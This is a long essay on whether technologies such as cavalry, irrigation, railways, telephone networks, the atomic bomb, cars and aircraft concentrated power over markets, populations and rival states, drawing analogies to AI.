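Pranav Khadpe and colleagues (2020) had 260 people read a metaphor for an AI chatbot and then use it. Human operators secretly wrote the chatbot's replies, without knowing which metaphor each person had read. People rated the chatbot more highly after a metaphor that suggested low competence, such as a toddler, than after one that suggested high competence, probably because the chatbot exceeded their expectations. In a separate study, though, people were more eager to try a system if the metaphor made it sound competent.

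These experiments give Sinha some support, but they measured opinions about crime policy and particular computer systems, and none used the horse or the jet engine. Khadpe's participants could also correct their first impression by using the chatbot. Someone who hears that people are the new horses has no similar way to check the claim, so the comparison could have a more lasting effect. To find out, researchers could give people the same evidence about AI, vary only the comparison, and ask for their forecasts twice, some weeks apart.

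## Whether technology decides who rules: weapons, irrigation and communication

AI may change who holds power over other people, as some earlier technologies did. Writers disagree about how much this depends on the technology itself. Technological determinism is the view that a technology's properties determine its social and political effects, regardless of a society's institutions. Few people hold this view in its pure form, but George Orwell came close in October 1945.

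### Orwell's rule

In *You and the Atom Bomb*, a newspaper essay published ten weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Orwell thought the most urgent question about the new weapon was how hard it was to make. He proposed that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple, though he expected exceptions. He called tanks, battleships and bombing planes "inherently tyrannical", and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades democratic.

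Orwell thought the musket had made the American and French revolutions possible because people could make it almost anywhere. Rifles were more complicated but still cheap and easy to smuggle, so Boers, Moroccans and even Tibetans could fight for their independence. After that, he wrote, every advance in weapons had favoured the state over the individual. By his count, five countries could fight a major war in 1939, and only three could by 1945.

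George Orwell reasoned that three or four countries at most could build atomic bombs. He thought they would probably agree not to bomb each other, and would use the threat against people who couldn't retaliate. He expected two or three super-states to divide the world between them in a permanent "cold war", and subject peoples to lose all power to revolt.

Few states did acquire the bomb, and they have avoided all-out war with one another. But Orwell was wrong about the subject peoples. France tested its first atomic bomb in the Algerian desert in 1960 and lost Algeria two years later to a movement that had fought mostly with light weapons. Most other European colonies also became independent within about thirty years of his essay. A government can destroy a city with an atomic bomb, but it can't use one to find rebels or collect taxes there. Orwell's rule doesn't distinguish control over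 rival states, for which very expensive weapons are useful, from control over a population, which depends on reaching individual people.

### The case for choices and institutions

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson put much more weight on deliberate decisions. Viswanath interviewed them about their book *Power and Progress* in *Why the Power of Technology Rarely Goes to the People*. They reject what they call the "productivity bandwagon", the belief that better technology eventually raises everyone's wages and health without anyone having to fight for it. They say these improvements took 120 years in Britain. Inventors introduced much new machinery between the 1720s and the 1840s, yet in the 1840s children as young as six were still pushing coal carts underground.

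Acemoglu says British workers' real incomes stagnated or fell, a bleaker account than the slow rise in wages that Mokyr and colleagues cite. He argues that this happened because employers used most of the new machines to replace workers, not to make them more productive. Britain also banned trade unions and was far from democratic, so workers had no means of claiming a share of the gains. American workers did much better after the Second World War. They had the vote and strong unions, and the government enforced laws against monopoly. Unions accepted new machines but insisted that employers train their members to use them.

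These cases are a century apart and differ in many ways besides politics. Acemoglu says the technology differed too, since American factories created many new technical jobs. He would reply that this was partly a choice, because business leaders and unions influenced which machines firms developed. But the unions had influence because employers needed workers and would lose money in a strike. If a technology removed the need for workers, it might also weaken the institutions that decide how people share the gains.

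### Whether technology disperses power

A more hopeful view is that technologies spread, and power spreads with them. Paul Tucker, a former central banker, sets it out in Engelsberg Ideas' *The fragile equilibrium of technology, liberty and power*. He argues that for three centuries technical progress has on the whole made it easier for people to resist their rulers. Firearms are his plainest example. He also cites Aristotle, who observed that Greek cities gave more people a political voice once they relied on hoplites, foot soldiers with large shields, as well as cavalry. Factories brought workers together, where they could organise and press for the vote. Tucker fears that surveillance technology may now reverse this pattern.

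History gives good evidence that weapons spread. Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021), in *Rise of the war machines*, recorded which of 46 military technologies each of 373 societies used. The societies come from 35 regions spread across every inhabited continent and cover almost 10,000 years, up to the Industrial Revolution. The researchers looked for the factors that best predicted a region's military technology a century later. Technology advanced faster when the world's population was larger, in regions closer to the Silk Routes across Asia, and after iron and horse riding arrived. The size of a state and the sophistication of its government made no detectable difference.

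Empires had no lasting advantage in weapons, because their neighbours could copy them. But a weapon can spread to every state without reaching the people those states rule. If ten kings all acquire cavalry, none gains much advantage over the others, but each may find it easier to put down a peasant revolt.

### Cavalry, iron and the size of states

In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) used the same databank, Seshat, to try to explain how large societies became, how many levels of command they had, and how specialised their governments were. They tested 17 possible causes, including trade, religion, irrigation, class division and war, in more than 100,000 combinations. The joint spread of iron and cavalry was by far the strongest predictor of all three outcomes. Farming and the general level of military technology also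 mattered. Irrigation, markets and money did not help predict any of the three outcomes.

For size, their best equation is

next S = −0.24 + 1.2S − 0.04S² + 0.10A + 0.00002T + 0.16H

S is the society's current size, combining its population, territory and largest town. The scale is logarithmic, so 6 corresponds to about a million people and 7 to ten million. A is the crop yield in tonnes per hectare, and T is the number of years since farming became common. H is 0 for a society with neither iron nor cavalry, 1 with one and 2 with both. The left-hand side is the size a century later.

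For a region where people have farmed for 4,000 years and harvest a tonne of grain per hectare, the equation gives the following growth if iron and cavalry arrive together and nothing else changes.

| Time since iron and cavalry arrived | Size compared with before |
|---|---|
| 1 century | 2 times |
| 2 centuries | 4 times |
| 4 centuries | 9 times |
| Eventually | about 25 times |

The last figure is very rough, because it depends heavily on how the coefficients are rounded. But the slow build-up fits the historical record. In each major region of Europe and Asia, very large empires appeared three or four centuries after cavalry did, and the biggest covered more than three million square kilometres. The Aztecs had good weapons and a capital of at least 150,000 people but no transport animals, and they controlled less than 30,000 square kilometres.

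The lesson of the horse for AI depends on which period we consider. From 1900, machines replaced the horse as a worker. For most of the previous three thousand years, the horse was a military technology, and mounted armies conquered or taxed farmers and foot soldiers. If AI is like the cavalry horse, the main danger is that those who have it will rule those who don't, which could happen even if everyone kept their jobs.

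The horse didn't always strengthen established states, though. Stateless herders on the steppe north of the Black Sea invented mounted warfare. In the eighteenth century the Comanches dominated the southern Great Plains and raided deep into Mexico using horses, which the Spanish had brought to America. Horses were cheap for people who lived on grassland, while China had to make great efforts to obtain enough of them. Orwell's rule therefore has to be about what a weapon costs a particular group, since that cost varies between groups.

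The 2022 study also does not show that cavalry made rulers more oppressive. Its measure of government includes judges, lawyers and legal codes as well as professional soldiers, and a large state with many officials may treat its subjects better or worse than a small chiefdom.

### Why correlation across societies does not establish cause

Cavalry and large states may be found together because mounted armies conquered their neighbours. Large states may also have been better able to afford cavalry, or a good position on a trade route may have brought a region both horses and wealth.

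Turchin and colleagues use the order of events to test whether cavalry produced large states or large states produced cavalry. They ask whether a society's use of cavalry in one century helps to predict its size in the next, after accounting for its current size. This is better than comparing societies at a single date, but something can predict a later event without causing it, as a falling barometer predicts a storm. Their stronger reason to doubt that large states produced cavalry is that stateless herders invented it. The late arrival of horses in the Americas also gives them a useful comparison.

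A common cause is harder to rule out. In the 2021 study, closeness to the Silk Routes predicted better weapons. The 2022 study didn't include distance from the routes among its 17 possible causes, although the researchers did check for the influence of neighbouring regions. Iron and cavalry spread so closely together that the statistics can't separate their effects. The 373 societies also aren't independent cases, because many succeeded one another in the same place or learned to ride from the same neighbours.

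Both studies also depend on one databank, Seshat. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* (Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, 2026) describes how a study based on Seshat, published in *Nature* in 2019, went wrong. The study found that complex societies came before belief in moralising gods. Critics showed that most of the relevant data were missing and that the researchers had treated the gaps as evidence that the belief was absent. When the critics used only the actual observations, the result reversed. *Nature* retracted the study in 2021.

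The military technology score has a similar weakness, because it counts a weapon as absent wherever there is no evidence that a society used it. Poorly documented societies will therefore look less well armed than they were. The measure of iron and cavalry is safer because it comes from separate data on when each spread.

A simulation can at least test whether the proposed mechanism would work. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* models three thousand years of history in Africa, Europe and Asia, starting with the spread of cavalry from the steppe. The simulation reproduces much of the growth in large states, and switching off parts of the mechanism shows which ones matter in the model. This makes cavalry a plausible cause but doesn't exclude other explanations.

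### The stirrup and feudalism

Historians had already argued for decades over the claim in Lynn White's *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962) that the stirrup led to feudalism in western Europe. A rider without stirrups who hits someone with a lance at full gallop may knock himself off his horse. With stirrups and a good saddle, he can hold the lance under his arm and put the horse's whole weight behind it. White argued that Charles Martel, who ruled the Franks in the early eighth century, saw this advantage. Martel seized land from the Church and gave it to followers who agreed to fight on horseback. Warhorses, armour and years of training were expensive, so the men who received this land became a ruling class that lived off peasants' work.

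Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton attacked the argument in 1963, and Bernard Bachrach did so in more detail in 1970. Archaeologists had found stirrups in very few graves of Frankish warriors from the period. Martel's armies spent much of their time besieging towns, where mounted charges were useless. Charging with the lance held under the arm became common only around 1100. Byzantine and Arab armies also adopted stirrups, yet their societies didn't develop the same system of granting land in return for military service.

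Most historians now accept that stirrups helped mounted soldiers but reject the claim that they created feudalism. Lynn White himself wrote that a new device only opens a door and does not force anyone to go through it. The stirrup was also one of several improvements, including better saddles and armour, that led to heavy cavalry. The criticism doesn't refute the broader link between cavalry and large states, because that link concerns horse riding as a whole and begins well over a thousand years before Martel. But it shows how easily a simple story about one invention can claim more than the evidence on dates supports.

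### Control of the water supply

The historian Karl Wittfogel argued in *Oriental Despotism* (1957) that large irrigation works needed strong central leadership, which grew into despotism. Archaeologists objected that states had existed for centuries before large-scale irrigation. *Irrigation and Autocracy* (Bentzen, Kaarsen and Wingender, 2017) tested a narrower claim, that countries whose farming depended on irrigation are more likely to have authoritarian governments today.

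Whoever controls an irrigation canal can cut off a farmer's water, which no one can do with rain. Canals are also expensive, so landlords or governments usually built them. A ruler who knows how much water a field received can estimate its harvest, which makes it hard for farmers to hide grain from the tax collector. Egyptian officials set taxes by the height of the Nile flood. In 1790, Mir Silim Khan united the small state of Hunza, in what is now Pakistan. He built large canals and gave villagers a timetable for planting, watering and harvesting, and his officials fined farmers who didn't follow it.

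Bentzen and colleagues used soil and climate to calculate the share of a country's farmland on which irrigation would more than double the harvest. That share is 100 per cent in Egypt and zero in Denmark. It does not depend on who governs, whereas a count of canals would be misleading because strong rulers may be better at building them. The researchers compared the share with a standard index of democracy that runs from −10 to 10.

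Countries that depended wholly on irrigation score about six points lower than countries that relied on rain. Jordan, with a share of 54 per cent, would therefore score about three points lower than a similar rain-fed country. The gap is nearly ten points before the researchers allow for differences between continents, so comparing Egypt directly with Denmark exaggerates the effect. They also found that people in districts suited to irrigation think less favourably of democracy than others in the same country.

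A dry climate could affect politics in other ways, and many of the driest countries also have oil. The researchers try to account for natural resources, religion and colonial history, but can't account for everything that goes with a dry climate. Their result doesn't contradict the 2022 study, in which irrigation did not predict the size or complexity of states. Irrigation may have done little to create states but made existing rulers harder to remove.

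Cheap drills and pumps have since weakened the mechanism, because a farmer with his own well doesn't need the ruler's canal. But authoritarian institutions can outlast the technology that helped create them, because the people who benefit from them will defend them.

### Railways and mass armies

Railways made rulers need far more of their subjects, even though Orwell's rule implies that railways should have favoured despots. Few technologies before 1900 cost more, and armies came to depend on them.

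Before railways, an army had to carry its food or take it from the land it crossed, so an army of millions would soon have starved. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) collects figures for the size of thirteen great powers' armed forces between 1600 and 2000, and compares the 443 cases where a figure was available for a country in a year of war.

| Century | Average size of armed forces in war years | Average share of the population |
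|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

They tested several possible turning points while allowing for lasting differences between countries. The French Revolution of 1789, which many historians credit with inventing the mass army, made no measurable difference to the size of armed forces across the great powers. After 1859, when France first made major use of railways in a war, armed forces had about two million more people, or 2.1 per cent of the population. After 1970, when cruise missiles became practical, the share fell by about the same amount.

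Dates alone are weak evidence, because much else changed after 1859 and the two world wars account for most of the increase. The researchers therefore also measured the length of each country's railways. Every extra 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers, or 32,000 to 35,000 after controlling for population, income, literacy and democracy. The researchers cite evidence that governments expecting war usually took over existing railways rather than building more, which makes it less likely that states built railways because they wanted big armies. They cite no similar evidence for their result on missiles, and great powers have fought few wars since 1970.

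A ruler who needs millions of soldiers has to give them a reason to fight. Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017) summarises a study by Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni, who argue that elites responded by taking less from the population, providing more public services and trying to make people more alike, for instance through common schooling. Onorato and colleagues found that democracies mobilised a larger share of their people than other states, by more than one percentage point. This fits the idea that people fight more readily for a government they can vote out, but it doesn't show whether democracy or mass mobilisation came first.

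Rulers who needed people's help didn't always grant them rights. Stalin raised one of the largest armies in history without giving his soldiers a free vote. When great powers began to need fewer soldiers, despotism didn't follow at once. Portugal, Spain, most of South America and much of eastern Europe became democracies between 1974 and 1990. Their governments still needed workers and taxpayers, so this period doesn't show what would happen if rulers needed neither.

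### The American telephone monopoly

Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876, and his company had a legal monopoly in the United States until the main patents expired in 1893 and 1894. Thousands of competitors then appeared, many of them farmers' cooperatives, and by 1907 they ran about half of the country's telephones.

AT&T, the parent company of the Bell system, recovered by buying competitors and refusing to connect others to its long-distance lines. A telephone is worth more when it reaches more people. If one company in a town has 1,000 customers, another has 500, and their networks aren't connected, a new customer can call twice as many people by joining the larger one. Each customer who joins then makes it more attractive to the next. In 1913, under pressure from the government, AT&T promised to connect independent companies to its long-distance lines. But Congress made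 mergers easier in 1921, and by mid-century AT&T served more than four fifths of American telephones.

Technology and law together ended AT&T's monopoly. Microwave towers allowed a small company, MCI, to carry long-distance calls without laying cable, and regulators approved its first route in 1969. The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974. In 1982 the company agreed to give up its local telephone businesses, which became seven separate companies on 1 January 1984. By the end of 2006, mergers had brought six of the seven under two owners.

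As Engelsberg Ideas notes, most European telephone monopolies belonged to the state. Networks were expensive to build and more valuable when large, which pushed both continents towards a single supplier, but politics decided who owned it and how long its monopoly lasted. This supports Acemoglu and Johnson, although the mergers after 1984 suggest that a government has to keep acting against the pressure to consolidate.

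Breaking up AT&T reduced one firm's control over a market but did not protect people from eavesdropping. In 1994 Congress required telephone companies to build their networks so that police with legal authority could tap calls. A government can listen through many companies if it can give orders to all of them.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and for four years no other country had one. The Manhattan Project had cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. The American and British governments also tried to buy up the world's known supplies of high-grade uranium ore. If expensive weapons and scarce materials were enough for a state to control its rivals, the United States should have been able to control its rivals during those four years.

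The United States got much less than that. It had only 13 atomic bombs in the middle of 1947 and about 50 a year later. During these years the Soviet Union installed communist governments across most of eastern Europe. In June 1948 it cut the roads and railways into West Berlin, and the Americans and British answered by flying in food and coal. American leaders doubted that so few bombs could defeat the Soviet army before it overran western Europe, and another atomic attack would have horrified many people.

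The monopoly ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Spies had supplied the design, and much of the uranium came from mines in eastern Europe. The CIA had thought 1953 the most likely date. The general expectation that Orwell reported, "a few years", was closer. The cost of the bomb has kept most countries from building one, and only nine have nuclear weapons today, but it couldn't stop a large and determined rival.

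One four-year monopoly is weak evidence. A government with more bombs, better ways to deliver them or fewer scruples might have used its lead to stop others from catching up. This case shows that a state can be the only one with the most powerful weapons ever built and still fail to dominate its rivals, if it has few of them and limited time to use them.

### The features that went with concentrated control

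Four features recur in these cases, and no technology has all of them to the same degree.

| Technology | Cost of getting started | Scarce input | Help in monitoring people | Rulers' need for ordinary people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canal irrigation | High | River water | A great deal | High, as farmers |
| Cavalry in farming states | High | Horses and pasture | Little | High, as farmers |
| Muskets and rifles | Low | None | Little | Higher, as soldiers |
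| Railways in war | Very high | Land for routes | Some | Much higher, as soldiers |
| Telephone network | High | Patents at first | A great deal | Little changed |
| Atomic bomb | Very high | Uranium | None | Somewhat lower, as soldiers |

A high fixed cost, the money someone must spend before a technology is usable, limits how many independent owners the technology can have. Whoever holds a scarce input can deny it to everyone else. These two features matter mostly for control over markets and rival states, and they can fade. Microwave towers made it cheaper to enter the telephone business, and the Soviet Union found its own uranium.

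Ease of monitoring affects control over a population more directly. Egyptian officials could use a measurement of the Nile to discover who was hiding grain, which a ruler can't do with an atomic bomb. Tucker cites research on China by the economist David Yang and others, who found that state surveillance reduces protest and that protests lead the state to invest in more advanced surveillance.

The history of railways suggests that rulers' need for ordinary people can matter more than whether those people can afford the technology. No private soldier could afford a railway, but railways made soldiers worth feeding, training and sometimes consulting. Rulers who need hardly anyone have been rare, because even those without mass armies needed farmers and taxpayers. The closest examples are some oil states, whose governments can live on the output of a small workforce, and many of these are autocracies.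 Norway is an exception. It was already a stable democracy when it discovered a large oil field in 1969, and voters kept control of the government that received the money.

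## Who gained control of the roads and the air

In 1909, 272 companies made cars in the United States. By 1941 nine were left, and three of them, General Motors, Ford and Chrysler, made more than four fifths of the country's cars. Even fewer firms came to make aircraft. But more people drove cars and flew in aircraft every decade, and governments gained powers over both. Who gained control therefore depends on whether we mean control over a market, a population or rival states.

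### Why three firms made most American cars

The economist Steven Klepper (2001), in *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital*, traces all 725 companies that made cars for sale in the United States between 1895 and 1966. Of these, 82 started in 1907 alone, but only 15 in the 44 years after 1922, although Americans were buying far more cars by then. Ford and General Motors made 38 per cent of the country's cars in 1911 and over 60 per cent in the 1920s.

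Klepper explains this by what research is worth to firms of different sizes. In a simplified form of his model, a car maker's yearly profit is

profit = (p − c + s)q − r

where p is the price of a car, c is the cost of making one with methods that every firm knows, q is the number of cars the firm makes, and r is what it spends on research. The research saves the firm s on every car, so a firm that makes more cars gains more from the same discovery.

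Suppose the saving in dollars is 0.02 times the square root of research spending, so each further dollar of research saves a little less. A firm then makes the most profit by spending (0.01q)² on research.

| Cars made a year | Most profitable research spending | Saving per car | Saving per car after paying for the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $10,000 | $2 | $1 |
| 100,000 | $1 million | $20 | $10 |
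| 1,000,000 | $100 million | $200 | $100 |

The numbers are invented, but they show how a large firm can undercut a small one even if its engineers are no cleverer. Klepper assumes that competitors copy every improvement within one period, so the large firm's advantage comes from being able to afford the next improvement, not from keeping secrets. Firms that started early had longer to grow. As they cut prices, newcomers could no longer make a profit and the weaker firms closed.

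This predicts that starting early helps a firm more as it gets older, and Klepper found that it did. Young firms closed at similar rates regardless of when they had started. But at age 15, firms that had started from 1895 to 1904 had a 76 per cent lower risk of closing each year than firms that had started after 1909, and at age 25 their risk was 90 per cent lower.

Other economists think that a single invention can drive out every firm that fails to adopt it. *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* attributes the wave of closures among American tyre makers in the 1920s to the Banbury mixer, a 1916 machine for mixing rubber. Klepper replies that under such theories early firms would have an advantage only while they were young, which is the opposite of what happened to car makers. However, his test relies on when firms opened and closed, not on their research spending. Dealer networks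 and well-known names could also explain part of the early firms' advantage.

Experience also mattered. Employees of the leading firms often left to start their own, and Klepper traces 41 car makers to four early companies in the Detroit area. *Scaling Production* disputes that these new firms made Detroit the centre of the industry, because it finds that Detroit was already leading by 1903. Neither disputes that a few firms came to control the industry.

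The three firms lost their control over the market as foreign manufacturers, especially Japanese ones, took many of their customers from the 1970s onwards. By 2008 the three firms sold fewer than half of the new cars in the United States.

### From the Wright patent to two makers of airliners

The American aircraft industry began with something closer to a legal monopoly. The Wright brothers' patent covered every known way to keep an aeroplane level from side to side. In 1914 an appeals court ruled that their main competitor, Glenn Curtiss, had infringed it, even though he used hinged flaps and the Wrights had originally twisted the whole wing. According to *Breakthrough innovations in aircraft and the intellectual property system, 1900-1975* (Mowery, 2015), the Wright company wanted $1,000 for every aircraft made in the country. American firms built only 49 aircraft in 1914, far fewer than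 their European competitors.

In 1917, when the United States entered the First World War, the government pressed aircraft manufacturers to form a patent pool. Each member let the others use its aircraft patents and paid $200 for every aircraft it built. Most of this money went to the Wright and Curtiss companies. *Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma* reports that the pool soon contained nearly 200 patents. Critics attacked it as an "air trust", a group of firms that had combined to control the industry.

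Most historians think the Wright patent had been holding American aviation back, but Katznelson and Howells argue in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up* (2015) that government officials made this up to get the patents cheaply. In *How the US government invented and exploited the “patent troll” hold-up myth* (2014), a summary for Oxford University Press, they point out that the Wrights sold licences early and never stopped Curtiss from building aircraft. They also suspect that the patent pool discouraged invention, because aircraft sales hardly grew for a decade afterwards.

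Mowery isn't convinced that the industry was healthy, because most of the evidence offered for this comes from 1914 to 1916, when European armies were ordering aircraft for the war. No American-designed fighter fought in it. But he accepts that nobody can separate the effect of the patents from that of the American military's neglect of aviation. The slow sales after 1917 are also weak evidence against the patent pool. The government cancelled over $100 million of orders when the war ended, and production of civil aircraft doubled in 1927 and more than doubled in 1928 while the pool was still operating.

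Whoever is right, patents don't explain why so few companies make large airliners now. The pool lasted until 1975, and Mowery finds little evidence that patents kept anyone out after 1917. The cost of designing a new aircraft was a much greater obstacle. Douglas spent about $3 million on the DC-3 in the 1930s and nearly $112 million on the DC-8 in the 1950s. Boeing spent nearly $2 billion on the 747, and the newest large airliners have cost over $20 billion each to develop. Even after adjusting for inflation, development costs rose by almost 20 per cent a year between 1930 and 1970.

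A company that spends $20 billion designing an aircraft has to recover $10 million on each one if it sells 2,000, or $40 million if it sells 500. Workers also get faster with practice. By most estimates, each doubling of the number built cuts the cost of making one more by up to 20 per cent. At 20 per cent, the tenth aircraft costs 48 per cent as much as the first, and the thousandth costs 11 per cent. A newcomer would pay over four times as much to build its tenth aircraft as an established firm pays to build its thousandth. The newcomer would also need mechanics and spare parts all over the world before airlines would trust it.

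These costs drove out experienced firms too. Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas brought out similar wide-bodied airliners in the early 1970s and split a market that was too small for both. Lockheed needed government help to survive and later stopped making airliners. Boeing took over McDonnell Douglas in 1997. Since then, Boeing and the European company Airbus have made nearly all large airliners. China's state-owned Comac put a competing model into airline service in 2023 but has sold few outside China.

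Governments did much to create this market. Between 1945 and 1982, the US Department of Defense paid for almost three quarters of research and development in the American aircraft industry. Boeing's 707 shared part of its development costs with a military tanker. European governments lent Airbus's member companies money to develop new models.

Governments also sometimes broke up control. By 1929 a single company, United Aircraft, owned Boeing, an engine maker, a propeller maker and an airline. A 1934 law made aircraft manufacturers give up their airlines, so they could not decide both which aircraft were on sale and who could fly them.

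### Few makers and many users

Use of both machines spread despite this concentration. Most American families had a car by 1926, when three companies were coming to dominate production. The DC-3 accounted for over 86 per cent of new airliners delivered to the main American airlines between 1936 and 1941, while the distance airlines flew within the country doubled. The cost of carrying a passenger one mile fell by nine tenths between 1933 and 1970. Airlines worldwide carried about 4.5 billion passengers in 2019, though many were the same people flying several times.

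Large firms helped to make this possible, because the savings that drove out small competitors also lowered prices. Like the tractor makers, General Motors couldn't control where a customer drove or switch the car off. The owner could sell it, lend it or have a local mechanic repair it. Airline passengers were less independent because they relied on an airline for every journey, but the airline, not Boeing, decided where its aircraft flew.

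### How pedestrians lost the street

Cars gave their drivers power over other people in the street. KCUR (2026), a Kansas City radio station, compares the city's streets in the early 1900s to a public park, where people walked, cycled and pushed carts as they liked, and children played. In 1906 the typical state speed limit in cities was ten miles an hour.

The historian Peter Norton's *Street Rivals* (2007) describes how drivers gained control of American city streets. In 1910, most city people thought that anyone who drove faster than a horse was responsible for whatever happened as a result. But people bought cars because they were faster than horses. Drivers could clear a street of pedestrians by refusing to slow down, since few people on foot would risk their lives to exercise whatever rights the law gave them. Traffic accidents probably killed more than 210,000 Americans in the 1920s,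 and about three quarters of those who died in cities were pedestrians.

Some people wanted to solve the problem by changing the cars. In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati, over a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a law requiring speed governors, devices that would shut off the engine at 25 miles an hour. The law would have removed the car's main advantage over other vehicles, and car dealers and motoring groups paid for a large campaign against it. Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati’s Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks* reports that supporters bought quarter-page newspaper advertisements, while opponents bought full-page ones warning that the city would lose business. Voters rejected the law by about seven to one.

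The money probably helped, but such a large margin suggests that many people with no stake in the car industry also opposed the law. Yet the idea had serious support among police chiefs. Three years later, a survey of American chiefs found 318 in favour of speed governors and 161 against.

The vote frightened the industry into trying to change what people thought streets were for. One of its main tools was the word "jaywalker". A "jay" was an ignorant person from the country, so a jaywalker was someone who didn't know how to walk in a city. Motoring clubs and safety campaigners spread the insult, and Boy Scouts handed out cards to people who crossed in the wrong place. In New York a clown let a slow-moving Ford bump into him repeatedly while the crowd laughed.

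The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major car maker except Ford, also offered newspapers a free service. Reporters filled in forms about local accidents, and the Chamber sent back statistics on who was to blame. Before the first forms came in, one of its leaders had announced that pedestrians caused most accidents. Norton found the word "jaywalker" or a variant in 124 articles in five large newspapers in 1924, compared with 119 in all the years up to 1922. Bruce Cobb, a New York traffic magistrate, suspected that the industry was blaming pedestrians to hide its own faults.

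In January 1925 Los Angeles began enforcing a traffic code that allowed downtown pedestrians to cross streets only at marked crossings. A Harvard student had written the code for a commission led by a Studebaker car salesman. At first the police mostly blew whistles at offenders and let passers-by laugh at them, because judges might have thrown out arrests. Other cities copied the code, and by 1930 most Americans accepted that streets were mainly for cars.

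The car industry didn't invent the whole idea of jaywalking. KCUR says that industry propaganda led Kansas City to arrest jaywalkers in 1912, the first such arrests in the country. But Norton dates most of the organised effort to the 1920s, and the earliest drawing of jaywalkers he found, in a Kansas City newspaper of 1911, shows people getting in the way of other pedestrians. The historian Scott Bottles gives the public a larger role, arguing that people in Los Angeles chose the car over public transport.

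Norton's evidence shows that the industry influenced this choice, but he can't show what people would have chosen without the campaign. As more people bought cars, more had a reason to want fast streets. A few organisations led the effort to change the rules, but they didn't end up controlling the streets. Millions of drivers gained the space that pedestrians lost, and many people were both drivers and pedestrians. Children and people who couldn't afford a car lost the most.

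### How the car enlarged the police

Governments gained a more lasting kind of control over the population. The legal historian Sarah Seo explains how in an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound. Before cars, American police forces were small and dealt mostly with people like drunks and vagrants. Then cities passed long lists of traffic rules, and almost everyone broke them, including doctors, bankers and others who had never had trouble with the police. Towns hired more officers to enforce the rules. Only five states had any kind of state police in 1905, but nearly all had one by the end of the 1930s, mainly for traffic.

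The courts gave these officers more freedom to act. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and before cars this usually meant that an officer needed a warrant from a judge. In *Carroll v. United States* (1925), a case about smuggled alcohol, the Supreme Court let officers stop and search a car without a warrant if they had good reason to think it was carrying illegal goods. Seo (2016) explains in *The New Public* that judges treated the car as part of the public world, where the protections of a private home did not apply. In *Cops and Cars*, the legal scholar Tracey Maclin (2019) finds that most of the court's judges still saw drivers' rights in essentially the same way nearly a century later.

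In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the court went further and ruled that an officer who has seen a traffic offence may stop the driver even if the officer really wants to look for drugs. This lets the police stop almost anyone they choose, because nobody drives perfectly for long. If a driver has a one in ten chance of breaking some rule in any mile, an officer who follows for 20 miles has an 88 per cent chance of seeing at least one offence (1 − 0.9²⁰).

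Seo thinks officers were originally given this freedom so they could be lenient with respectable drivers. The same freedom later made it easier for them to single out racial minorities. A reviewer on Bunk, a history website, objects that American police had restricted the movements of Black people and immigrants long before there were cars. On this view, the car strengthened an existing form of control and also extended police power to new groups.

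The ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933 also contributed, since it gave the police a reason to search cars and led to the Carroll case. But the enlarged police forces and the rule about warrants both outlasted the ban. Cars gave people more freedom to travel but also gave the state more occasions to stop them. Carmakers' control over their market had little to do with this, since the police could stop any make of car.

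### Who owns the sky

Before the First World War, lawyers disagreed about whether the air should be open to everyone, like the high seas, or belong to the country below. The war made governments much less willing to let foreign aircraft fly over their countries. In the Paris Convention of 1919, they agreed that every state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over the air above its territory. The Chicago Convention, which 52 states signed in December 1944, repeats the rule and adds that no scheduled international airline may fly into or over a country without its permission.

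This result was far from certain at Chicago. Zaidi (2021), in *Wings for Peace*, describes widely differing plans for aviation after the war. Australia and New Zealand wanted an international body to own and run the main air routes. Britain wanted an international authority to divide the traffic, while the United States, which had most of the world's transport aircraft, wanted its airlines to be free to compete. The delegates couldn't agree on how to share routes, so governments kept negotiating them in pairs.

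The rule gives even a weak state some control over a strong one's airlines, which may need permission from dozens of governments however good their aircraft are. This control matters most for countries on busy routes. When Russia closed its airspace to European airlines in 2022, Finnair's flights from Helsinki to Tokyo took about 13 hours instead of nine and a half.

Legal sovereignty over airspace could not stop bombers, however, and in the years between these two agreements many people feared that whoever had the most bombers would control everyone else.

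### The plan to put aviation under world control

On 10 November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a leading member of the British government, told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through". He thought fighters would rarely find the attackers in time, so a country could defend itself only by killing the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy killed its own. *World police for world peace* (2009) recounts that he spoke favourably of abolishing all air forces and putting civil aviation under international control, though without much hope.

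Baldwin included civil aviation because people thought an airliner could easily be turned into a bomber. If every country scrapped its bombers and kept its airliners, the country with the most airliners would have the strongest air force, and disarmament would have increased the danger of air attack.

The Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in February 1932, gave supporters of international control their best chance. Cambridge University Press' *Technological Internationalism* (2021) describes plans for countries to hand over their bombers and large airliners to the League of Nations, the predecessor of the United Nations, and keep only light aircraft. The League would run a world airline and use its own air force against any country that broke international law.

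The historian Waqar Zaidi, in *Technological Internationalism and World Order*, points out that supporters of these plans wanted to keep bombers but put them in the hands of experts loyal to the world rather than to one country. Until about 1930, many had hoped that disarmament would be enough. Zaidi (2021), in *The Shape of Things to Come*, finds that British supporters then became more radical and came to see aviation as a way to transform relations between states.

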